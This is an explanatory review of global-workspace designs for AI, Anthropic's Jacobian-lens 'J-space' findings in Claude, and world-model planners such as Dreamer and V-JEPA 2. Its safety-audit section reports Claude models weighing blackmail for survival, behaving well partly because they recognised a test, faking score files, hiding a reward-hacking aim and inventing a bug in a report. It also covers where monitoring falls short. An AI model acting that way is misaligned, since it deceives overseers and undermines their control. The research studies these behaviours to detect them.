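Fountas and colleagues introduced the Global Key-Value Workspace in 2026. According to Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, it selects some components of a pretrained model's attention cache, writes them to a workspace, and broadcasts the result back to all the components. Huang and Wang report that this improved reasoning, but they give no scores, model sizes or baselines.

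Selecting fewer components reportedly kept much of the benefit of a full broadcast and took less computation. If a smaller selection keeps only part of the benefit, the capacity limit saves computation but doesn't improve the reasoning. In the bouncing-ball result, by contrast, a smaller store made the model better.

The extra processing could also explain the gain. *Bottlenecked Transformers*, a related project by Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, shows how to check. It adds a small network that rewrites parts of a frozen model's cache after each line of reasoning, an idea taken from memory consolidation in the brain. The paper compares this system on seven mathematics benchmarks with the same model given 16 "pause" tokens, which provide extra computation without the new network. A test of a workspace needs that baseline and also a module of the same size that rewrites the cache without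 selecting or broadcasting anything.

### Agents in place of modules

A workspace can also consist entirely of prompts. *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (Shang, 2026) assigns the theory's roles to several language-model agents that share a written memory. In each cycle, one agent retrieves relevant records, a second proposes several thoughts, and a third scores each thought from −5 to +5. A fourth picks the winning thought and chooses whether to answer the user or run another cycle. The winning thought goes into the shared memory, where all the agents can see it.

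Shang also tries to stop the agents from repeating themselves by adjusting the temperature, the setting that controls how random the generated text is:

T = T_base + α e^(−βH)

H measures how evenly the latest thought is spread over several clusters of meaning, and α and β are constants. When H falls to 0, the temperature rises by the full α. But a thought that fits into only one cluster has a low H whether it is new or repeated, so the rule may add randomness even when the agents are making progress.

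This design tests the theory less directly than a built workspace does. The theory's specialised processes compete in parallel, whereas these agents take turns in a fixed order and one of them chooses the winner. The agents can be copies of one model with different instructions, and that model can already combine information by itself. Better answers could come from the prompts, the retrieved records or the extra model calls rather than the workspace, so a fair baseline would be a single agent with the same records and number of calls. Shang presents the system as an engineering framework and mentions no measured gain in the abstract. The design helps oversight because it broadcasts text, which people can read, whereas the other designs broadcast vectors.

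### Whether a model uses its workspace

A model with a workspace may perform well without using it. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) trained two small models with four modules and a competitive broadcast, but let one module read all the input. Both models answered every test question. When He and Wu blocked the broadcast, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct, because that one module was producing the answers on its own.

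He and Wu then built AFGW, a language model with 6.9 million parameters that divides the facts between modules. One module has the facts about who holds each object, and another has those about where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine the two. It answered 98% of such questions correctly, and blocking the broadcast lowered its accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points.

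This ablation exaggerates what the workspace contributes. Without the broadcast, the models answered 21 to 27% of the questions correctly, although the best possible guesses from one module's facts would have been right 46 to 53% of the time. A model that has learned to rely on a component can do worse without it than a model that never had it. A fair test would compare these models with ones trained without the workspace.

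Blocking the broadcast also doesn't reveal what it carries. The first module might send the name of the person holding the football, or it might already have the answer and send that. He and Wu separated these cases by inserting a message from a different story. In the original story, Bill is in the hospital and Jeff, who has the football, is in the room. In the other, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. A model asked where the football is will answer "room" if it ignores the inserted message, "kitchen" if it passes on a finished answer, and "hospital" if it combines the message with its own facts. AFGW gave the combined answer in 97% of cases.

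That is good evidence that the modules use the broadcast, but not that a workspace is the best way to connect them. The result also held when He and Wu replaced the learned competition with equal, fixed weights, and when modules sent messages directly to each other. In a variant where one message went to three receivers, all three correctly combined it with their own facts in 84% of cases, so a broadcast can serve several modules at once. Neither experiment shows a gain in accuracy over a conventional network of the same size.

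None of these projects trained a frontier-scale model with a workspace from the start. Goyal and colleagues' language model had eight layers and was trained on about 103 million tokens, while Ouro was trained on about 75,000 times as many. Nobody yet knows how many slots a large model would need, or whether the benefit would shrink with more data, as it did for convolution. To find out, researchers would need to train models of several sizes, with and without a workspace, using equal compute, as Chen and colleagues did for looping. The gain could be small if large transformers already learn to select and share information in a similar way.

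## Checking whether an ordinary model already has the component

Large transformers appear to develop something like a workspace without anyone building one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026) provides the main evidence and comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to the paper, Claude developed a small set of internal representations during training that it can report, hold in mind on request and reuse in several kinds of reasoning. If the finding is right, an added workspace has to outperform the one the model already has, so a designer should look for the existing one first.

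### How the Jacobian lens works

Neuroscientists usually identify the conscious contents of a person's mind by asking for a verbal report. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for internal patterns that make Claude more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, has four steps:

1. Run a text through the model and pick a layer ℓ and a token position t.
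2. Calculate how a tiny change to the vector there would alter the final layer's vectors at that position and all later ones. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes this effect.
3. Average the matrices over many positions and 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix J_ℓ for the layer.
4. Multiply any vector h from that layer by J_ℓ, then apply the model's usual last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

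In symbols:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over texts and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm rescales the vector, and W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. The output is a ranked list of words.

Averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from effects that depend on one context. Suppose a small push in some direction changes the score of "spider" by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 in three texts, and the score of "eight" by 0.9, −0.5 and −0.4. The averages are 0.2 and 0, so the lens links the direction to "spider" but not to "eight". An older method, the logit lens, reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. It works well near the output but is unreliable in earlier layers.

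The lens gives each token one direction at each layer. J-space is the set of vectors made by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Without this limit, J-space might include every vector, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the vectors have dimensions. The J-space part of a vector is the closest match that a few directions can produce, and it accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. This part has meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. After that, it mostly reflects the next word the model will write.

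### Testing the properties of a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens ranked "Soccer" first. When they replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong rugby pattern, the model answered "Rugby". The swap was partly bound to work, because the lens selects directions for their effect on output. A harder test is whether other representations of the same concept would work as well, so they obtained each concept's full representation without using the lens, split it into the parts inside and outside J-space, and swapped each part separately.

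**Silent reasoning.** They did the same for prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to identify the spider before it can answer "8". Replacing the spider pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer to "6". The table gives the share of trials in which a swap had the intended effect.

| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item among the top five outputs | Reasoning: new answer ranked first |
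|---|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside J-space | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside, with J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside J-space made up 6–7% of a concept's representation in the report test and 10–15% in the reasoning test, yet it had most of the effect. The part outside J-space still changed more than a quarter of the reasoning answers. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers held J-space fixed, so it probably came from later layers writing the concept back into J-space.

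Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answers. If the spider pattern also contained a trace of "8", and the animal swap were changing the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth. Similarly, when Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens's top-ranked number was 21, then 42 in later layers, then 49.

**Deliberate control.** Claude copied an unrelated sentence while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", although neither word was in the text. Concepts almost never appeared in the lens without such an instruction. The model had only partial control, since a concept it was told to ignore appeared less often than one it was told to think about, but more often than one that wasn't mentioned.

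**Reuse.** A shared store should supply the same content to many operations. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the J-space representation of "France" with that of "China" while the model answered prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to match. The evidence for broad reuse is weaker than this example suggests. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in J-space, either because the model was using other representations or because the lens gave the wrong direction for the concept.

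**Selectivity.** In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A test with line lengths gave a similar result. To continue a passage with evenly wrapped lines, the model has to track how many characters each line contains, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. Numbers appeared when the model was asked for the count, and swapping them changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model can therefore hold and use information that the lens does not show.

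In the last test, an ablation, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token across a band of layers. They spared directions for tokens the model was likely to write next, to disrupt its reasoning rather than its immediate output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but scores for classifying sentiment, finding an answer in a passage and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Performance on translation, summarising and sonnet writing fell well below that of an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

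Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, which suggests that written text can partly substitute for J-space. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will depend on J-space. MMLU and TriviaQA both test stored knowledge, but performance fell sharply only on TriviaQA, which doesn't offer answers to choose from.

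The researchers also looked for a mechanism that could broadcast J-space contents through the model. In the middle layers, the feed-forward networks amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. A small group of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, copied J-space contents particularly well. When the researchers disabled the top 1% of these heads, the model's success rate at reporting a concept they had inserted fell from 54% to 9%. Its predicted next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they disabled randomly chosen heads. These results are stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than the lens readings alone.

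### What the lens reveals in safety audits

If a model's silent reasoning passes through J-space, an auditor can read some of what the model leaves out of its answers. Gurnee and colleagues tried this on a known test in which Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to switch the model off later that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" as the model read about the affair and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional".

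The researchers then removed the directions for words of this second kind. Afterwards, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds. The model's good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, which its answers alone could not have shown. Removing so many directions may have disturbed the model in other ways, so the 7% blackmail rate is not an estimate of what it would do in a real office.

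The lens also showed signs of misconduct in Claude Opus 4.6. When asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in J-space as it typed the false values. Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that grade its answers, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the prompt was simple arithmetic. They never appeared in a model without the hidden aim, and neither word appeared with the logit lens. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for, and an auditor who didn't would have to notice them among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

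The lens has other limitations. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and some concepts may not appear at all. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so a list containing "user" and "deceive" would not show who was deceiving whom. Some readings make no sense to people. A harmful habit that training has made automatic might bypass J-space, as the character count did. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens as one monitoring tool among several and do not claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in it.

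They also found a way to change what enters J-space. They took Claude Haiku 4.5's partly finished tasks, added a question such as what the most honest next step would be, and trained the model only on answers to that question. They then tested the model without asking the question. One test asked for a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. The training lowered the average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second honesty test, removal reversed only part of the gain, but both results support the claim that J-space contents influence behaviour.

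### What is missing from the brain's version

Anthropic invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the neural version of workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They accept that J-space contents are available for flexible use throughout the network, the first of their two criteria for consciousness in a machine, and they see early signs of the second, self-monitoring. They are particularly interested that the structure emerged through training, which suggests that brains and language models may have reached a similar solution to the same problem.

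Dehaene and Naccache revised part of their list of differences because Anthropic ran new experiments in response to their first draft. One item was ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. To test for it, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the model's state varied smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it switched sharply from one country to the other. Dehaene and Naccache still think ignition has not been fully demonstrated, partly because contents seem to compete less strongly than in people.

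Capacity also differed. About 25 J-space directions are active at a time, whereas human working memory usually holds three or four items. The gap is probably smaller than these counts suggest, because several directions can express one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

The most important difference is recurrence. In the brain, loops between regions keep a thought active for as long as necessary and generate activity even at rest. A standard transformer has no such loops within a forward pass and does nothing until it receives an input. Dehaene and Naccache mention two partial substitutes. Successive layers can do successive steps, as in the arithmetic example, and each written token returns to the model as input. Gurnee and colleagues add that a transformer can imitate any recurrent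 network for as many steps as it has layers, after which it must output a token to continue. Adding loops would remove that limit and bring the model closer to the theory. It would also let the model sustain a thought longer without writing it as readable text.

Dehaene and Naccache also note that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of individual conversations. They proposed further tests based on experiments with people, and Anthropic has run one of them. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name a different country. Removing the direction for "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked, but made it about five times as likely to name France when it was supposed to name another country. This suggests that the early part of J-space helps the model suppress an obvious answer, as the prefrontal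 cortex does in people.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues separate three claims that the word "workspace" can blur together. They find strong evidence for the weakest, that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning. They see signs of the second, that these representations form one unified stream, but are not convinced. The strongest claim is that the model has the workspace the theory describes, which collects and distributes information among specialised modules, but nobody has identified such modules in Claude. They also warn that J-space directions might seem to broadcast widely only because the lens selects directions with large effects. In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports a partial replication on an open-weight model.

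All this evidence concerns access, meaning what information a system can report and use, and doesn't establish whether the system has subjective experience. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), says the results don't show whether Claude feels anything. Butlin and colleagues think the findings make experience somewhat more likely but remain highly uncertain, since experience might require a living body or some other condition that a language model lacks. Dehaene and Naccache expect that no separate question about experience will remain once science has explained access in enough detail. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing J-space contents made Claude's descriptions of its own experience flat and mechanical, but it did the same to Claude's descriptions of imaginary people. J-space therefore seems to support that kind of language whoever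 it describes. A designer choosing an architecture for its performance doesn't need to settle whether the system has experience.

### Does the workspace do the work?

The message-swapping test by He and Wu, described in the previous section, distinguishes a module that passes on a finished answer from one that combines a message with its own facts. They did not apply the test to J-space, but they name it as a natural next target, and their other results show why the test would be worth running there.

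He and Wu trained two small models with the same architecture on different data. Both answered nearly every question correctly, and both failed when the workspace was blocked. An ordinary swap, in which a passed-on answer and a newly worked-out one look identical, also affected both in the same way. In a stricter test that distinguishes the two, one model passed on the other story's finished answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the second model combined the message with the receiver's own facts in all 512. Finding a workspace therefore doesn't show how a model uses it, and training can produce either result.

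Ablation can also make a workspace look less important than it is, because a system may use a component that it can do without. He and Wu built two models with a second route between their modules. Blocking the workspace reduced correct answers out of 512 by only 22 in one model and 6 in the other, because the second route could take over. Yet inserting a different message changed 76 and 134 answers, respectively, to the ones expected if the receiver was using that message.

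He and Wu's test of an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was narrower. The model first wrote a name, then looked up that name in a table of codes. When He and Wu inserted the internal representation of a different name, the model gave that name's code from its own table in 71 of 128 answers, up from 12. Researchers could test J-space similarly by inserting "China" into a prompt with its own table of invented country codes. If the model gave China's code from that table, J-space would have supplied the country rather than a stored answer. Gurnee and colleagues' timing test already suggests this, but less directly.

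Huang and Wang tested selection in nine models that process both images and text, using a version of the Jacobian lens adapted for images. They showed each model 100 photographs and asked about three objects in each, without naming them. The questions had almost no effect on which object's name ranked highest in the early layers, but in the middle layers the requested object increasingly outranked the other two. The effect was much smaller with a plain grey image, so most of it came from selecting information in the picture rather than from clues in the question. The researchers had used lens readings to help define where the "workspace" layers began and ended, which partly explains the better readings inside those layers but not the contrast with the grey image.

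They also found that using one word per concept is sometimes not enough. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "Ottawa" when it was shown a Canadian flag and asked for the country's capital. Swapping the single directions for "Canada" and "Australia" didn't change that answer, but replacing the model's activity along 25 directions for each country changed it to "Canberra". A test that uses only a concept's name could therefore miss a representation that the model is using.

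Huang and Wang then tested whether such representations were sufficient and necessary for the answer. To test sufficiency, they copied the country information from a run with the flag into a run with a grey image. With 35 directions per country, this recovered the right capital in about 85% of cases. To test necessity, they replaced the country information in the flag run with that from the grey run. The representation was both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of cases, so the models usually had another way to reach the answer. In all three model families, larger models' answers depended less on these directions. An overseer who tries to stop a line of reasoning by deleting a concept may therefore have less success with larger models.

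Before adding a workspace, a designer can run these checks on the existing model. Anthropic has released code for the lens, which needs no extra training. If the lens shows intermediate results and swapping them changes the answer to match, an added workspace would duplicate at least part of what the model already does. It might still be worth adding for control, because designers can set the capacity and entry rules of a workspace they build, whereas nobody yet knows what determines which contents enter J-space.

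### World models that nobody built

Models can also learn about the state of an environment without a separate world model. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The transformer was given lists of moves, but not the board or the rules. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square from the transformer's vectors, and the best probes misread only about 2% of squares. When the researchers edited the vectors to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match, so the transformer was using this information.

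Simple linear probes had failed in that study, with error rates of about 20%. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that such probes worked well when trained to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" instead of black from white. A failed search may therefore mean only that the researchers described the component differently from how the network represents it. Dehaene and Naccache cite a similar 2024 result in chess, where a model trained only on written moves learned to represent the board and estimate a player's rating.

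A representation of the board is only part of a world model, which must also predict what an action will change. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that any sufficiently general agent must have learned such predictions. Their theorem assumes an environment with fixed rules and a finite number of fully visible states, where the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes the agent can pursue any goal with a limited number of successive steps, at a success rate close enough to the best possible. An observer can then recover the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

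Suppose pushing a sticky door opens it with some unknown probability. The observer gives the agent ten pushes and a choice of two goals, opening the door at most three times or more than three times. A competent agent will pursue the more likely goal, and its first action can reveal which one it chose. The observer then repeats the question with higher limits. If the agent chooses "more than six" when the limit is six but "at most seven" when the limit is seven, the probability is between about 0.64 and 0.74. More pushes narrow the range, so agents that can handle longer goals must have more accurate models.

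The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate goals, and a language model that handles some long tasks but fails at others doesn't clearly meet its conditions. The theorem also doesn't show where in the network the predictions are, or that the agent uses them to compare plans before acting. So an agent that meets the conditions might still benefit from a separately trained world model, if that model made the predictions easier to inspect or use in planning.

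## Adding a world model that plans

A separately trained world model can help a system choose actions either during training or while it is acting. The Dreamer agents practise on imagined experience during training, then act without consulting the model. V-JEPA 2, which Meta researchers used to control robot arms, searches through imagined outcomes before each movement. Both predict latent states instead of full images, so each imagined step takes much less computation.

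### Practising in imagination

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, present DreamerV3, and Nature published the work in 2025. The agent learns by trial and error, and its world model has four main parts:

- **Memory:** h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})
- **Encoder:** z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)
- **Transition predictor:** ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)
- **Reward predictor:** r̂_t ~ p(r̂_t | h_t, z_t)

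Here x_t is the image at step t, a_t the action, z_t a compact code for the current image, and h_t a summary of what came before. The sign ~ means the network samples from a range of possible outcomes. The encoder uses the image to produce the code, whereas the transition predictor has to produce the same code without the image. Once training has made their outputs similar, the predictor can supply codes without new images from the camera. A decoder also reconstructs the image from h_t and z_t, which forces the code to keep useful information.

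Two more networks learn the behaviour. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a state. One imagined rollout goes as follows:

1. The agent takes a real moment from its stored experience and encodes it.
2. The actor picks an action, such as swinging a pickaxe.
3. The memory network computes the next h, and the transition predictor draws the next z from it.
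4. The reward predictor estimates the reward, and another network estimates whether the game continues.
5. The agent repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has 16 states.

It then works backwards to calculate the return R of each state:

R_t = r_t + γ c_t [(1 − λ) v_{t+1} + λ R_{t+1}]

In this version of the formula, r_t is the reward for the step, v_{t+1} is the critic's estimate for the next state, and γ, set to 0.997, discounts later rewards. The factor c_t is 1 unless the game ends, and λ sets how much weight the imagined sequence gets relative to the critic. The return of the last state is the critic's estimate, so the agent can account for rewards more than 16 steps away.

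Suppose a rollout has four states, γ is 1 and λ is 0.5. The critic's estimates are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, and only the third action earns a reward, of 1. The returns, from last to first, are 0.2, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.65. The return from the first state is 0.35 higher than the critic's estimate. Without the agent making a move in the game, training makes the actor more likely to choose the first action in that state and raises the critic's estimate for that state.

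### What Dreamer achieved, and from how much data

Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and 3D mazes. On the mazes, it did better after 100 million steps than two earlier agents had after a billion, although those agents were not designed for data efficiency. It also beat PPO, a standard method without a world model, in every group of tasks. These comparisons are between whole systems, so an ablation is more informative about the world model. Performance fell much further when the researchers stopped image reconstruction from shaping the latent states than when they stopped reward and value prediction from doing so.

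The best-known test is finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. The player has to gather materials and craft a series of tools, ending with an iron pickaxe.

| Agent | Learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1,400 hours of its own play | Every trained agent found diamonds |
| VPT, imitation only | 270,000 hours of web video, labelled with the help of 2,500 hours of recorded play | Made sticks in 53% of games |
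| VPT, with trial and error | The same, plus 194,000 hours of its own play | Found diamonds |
| Gemma 3 agent | 2,541 hours of recorded play | Iron pickaxe in 11% of games, no diamonds |
| Dreamer 4 | The same 2,541 hours | Iron pickaxe in 29%, diamonds in 0.7% |

DreamerV3's result is the number of agents that found a diamond at some point in training, not the share of games in which they found one. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) describes DreamerV3's success as only occasional and suggests that weak long-term memory may be why. DreamerV3 also had simplified controls for crafting, while VPT and Dreamer 4 used a mouse and keyboard.

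Dreamer 4 never played Minecraft during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, wanted a method that would suit robots, for which trial and error can be slow and dangerous. They first trained a two-billion-parameter model to predict recorded video given the players' actions. They then trained it to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally let the policy, which chooses the actions, practise inside the model. The agent obtained a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 test games, or about seven games.

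The Gemma 3 agent is the most relevant baseline for choosing between a world model and a language model. It started from a vision-language model trained on far more data than Dreamer 4, and it learned to imitate the same recordings. Experiments separated two reasons why Dreamer 4 did better. An agent that only imitated players, but started from the world model's internal representations, beat the Gemma 3 agent. Practice in imagination then raised the success rate further and shortened the time to each milestone. Learning to predict video therefore helped even before the agent used the predictions to practise. Gemma 3 was a small model by the standards of its time, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest language models.

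Labelled actions are expensive to collect, but the model needed fewer of them than expected. When it had all 2,541 hours of video but the actions for only 100 of them, it gained 85% to 100% of the benefit of having every action, depending on the measure of image quality. A robotics company could in principle learn most of its world model from ordinary video and record its own robots' actions for a much shorter time.

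### Predicting representations instead of pixels

In 2022 LeCun proposed a different kind of world model, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It encodes both the present and the future, then predicts the encoded future from the encoded present, without using a decoder. In lecture slides, LeCun (2026) argues that models which generate images have to predict every detail, including unpredictable ones.

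Removing the decoder makes collapse possible, where the encoder gives every image the same vector, so the prediction is always perfect but the model has learned nothing. LeCun lists two groups of remedies. One trains the encoder against a second version of itself, and the other rewards it for keeping its vectors informative.

DreamerV3's ablation showed that the agent depended heavily on reconstructing images, which seems to count against LeCun. But the test compared reconstruction with learning from rewards alone, not with a JEPA objective. Small details also matter more in a video game, where a few pixels can be an enemy, than in a video of a kitchen. None of this settles whether reconstruction or a JEPA objective is better for a given task.

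*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the idea to robots. The researchers trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze it. On top they trained a predictor with about 300 million parameters, using less than 62 hours of video in which people operated a robot arm by remote control. The recordings had no labels for the task or for success. The predictor P minimises two errors:

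L = average of |P(a, s, z up to step k) − z_{k+1}| + |P(a₁, a₂; s₁, z₁) − z₃|

Here z is the encoded image, s the position of the robot's hand and gripper, and a the change in that position. The first term measures predictions one step ahead. The second makes the model predict two steps ahead from its own intermediate prediction, as it must when it plans.

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner encodes it as z_goal and looks for the actions that minimise

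E = |P(a₁ … a_T; s, z) − z_goal|

The planner samples 800 candidate action sequences at random, keeps the best, samples again around them, and does this ten times. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then takes a new picture and plans again. In the timed comparison, each sequence was a single action, so the robot planned only one step ahead.

The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, which imitates recorded robot movements, and, in the second laboratory, with Cosmos, which generates video. The table gives success rates as percentages.

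| Task | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 | 60 | 0 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 | – | – |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 | – | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 | 80 | 0 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

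V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action, while Cosmos took four minutes even though it considered a tenth as many candidates. One pick-and-place attempt with Cosmos would take over an hour. This is good evidence that a compact predictor makes planning more practical. It is weaker evidence against generating images, because Cosmos also planned by comparing latent states, and the two models differed in size and training data.

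The comparison with Octo has a similar gap, because Octo differs from V-JEPA 2 in its encoder as well as in having no planner. Dreamer 4's experiments suggest that a good encoder alone can help a lot, so a fairer baseline would be an imitation policy built on V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder.

The system also needed human help. For pick-and-place tasks, people supplied two extra photographs, one of the robot grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

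### Longer plans in 2026

Planning further ahead is hard because small prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are 100 two-step plans but 10 billion ten-step plans. One remedy is a hierarchy in which a slow model chooses intermediate goals and a faster one works out how to reach them. The slow model's goals would replace the extra photographs that V-JEPA 2 was given as intermediate goals.

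Much of this work involves LeCun, who founded the Paris company AMI Labs. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* dates the company's launch to January 2026, and IBM reports that it has raised $1.03 billion. French Tech Journal (2026) describes a hierarchical JEPA released on 5 October. With three levels, its success rate in a simulated maze reportedly rose from 18% to 73%. Extra levels add parameters and planning time, so a fair test would also give a single-level model the same amount of both.

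French Tech Journal describes LeWorldModel, a model by LeCun and colleagues at Meta and the Mila institute with only about 15 million parameters. It needs just two training objectives to avoid collapse and reportedly plans 48 times faster than alternatives based on large pretrained models. That speed could matter more to a robot than a small gain in accuracy, because a robot that replans often can correct its mistakes.

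*V-JEPA 2*'s method assumes that a state close to the goal in latent space is also close to it in reality. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that this kind of planning is optimal if the latent state is a linear, orthogonal transformation of the true state. Such a transformation can rotate or reflect the space but preserves all distances, so the shortest latent route is also the shortest real one. The proof gives designers a target, but they would still have to check how closely a trained model meets it.

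### Two planners closer to neuroscience

Active inference is a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It holds that animals choose actions partly for their expected results and partly for what they will learn. *AXIOM* (2025), from the company VERSES, builds a game-playing agent on this idea. The agent divides each image into objects, learns simple rules of motion such as falling or bouncing, and learns what happens when objects meet. It then imagines several sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest total of

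expected reward score + expected information gain

summed over the steps. The information gain measures how much the agent expects a plan to teach it about how objects interact. An action with little immediate reward can therefore win early in training, when the agent knows little.

VERSES tested AXIOM on ten simple games of its own design, giving each agent only 10,000 steps. In six games, AXIOM's mean score was higher than those of both DreamerV3 and BBF, an efficient method without a world model. It tied for the best mean in two and came last in the other two, Cross and Drive. AXIOM has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for the version of DreamerV3 tested. The table shows some of the scores, including those of AXIOM with one part removed. "Merging" is a step that combines similar learned rules so that the agent can generalise from single events.

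| Game | DreamerV3 | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | AXIOM without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | −21 | 190 | 207 | 45 |
| Hunt | 6 | 206 | 216 | 48 |
| Bounce | 14 | 27 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −27 | −68 | −7 | −34 |
| Drive | −45 | −49 | −32 | −67 |

Removing the information gain raised the mean score in eight of the ten games, though many of the differences are within the variation between runs. In such a short test, exploring can lose more points than it gains. Information gain, the part of AXIOM most specific to active inference, was therefore not the source of its advantage. Merging clearly helped in several games. The assumption that the world consists of objects probably helped too, since VERSES built it in by hand and designed the games around objects. Harder settings such as Atari and Minecraft are left to future work.

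The other design comes from research on the hippocampus, where brain activity in resting rats sometimes traces a route that the animal has yet to take. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning*, a group that includes Wolfgang Maass of Graz University of Technology, turn this into a planner without a deep network. It learns a map in which each action is a step in some direction:

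ŝ_{t+1} = ŝ_t + V a_t

u_t = W(s* − ŝ_t)

The first equation predicts the next state ŝ, and the second scores every action by how well it points towards the goal s*. V and W are learned matrices. The planner adds random noise to the scores, rules out impossible actions and picks the highest-scoring one left. Suppose the agent is at (0, 0) on a grid and the goal is at (3, 1). Moving right scores 3, up 1, down −1 and left −3, so the planner simulates moving right and scores the actions again from (1, 0). Different noise gives different routes, and the agent can choose between them.

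Changing the goal requires no retraining, because s* is an input. The tasks were small: moving around a two-dimensional area, finding paths through random networks of 32 or more points, and taking apart silhouettes made of building blocks. After practising on silhouettes of five blocks, the planner could take apart silhouettes of eight. When each method had fewer than 20 attempts, this planner did substantially better than a standard trial-and-error learner and a planner that searches with a learned model.

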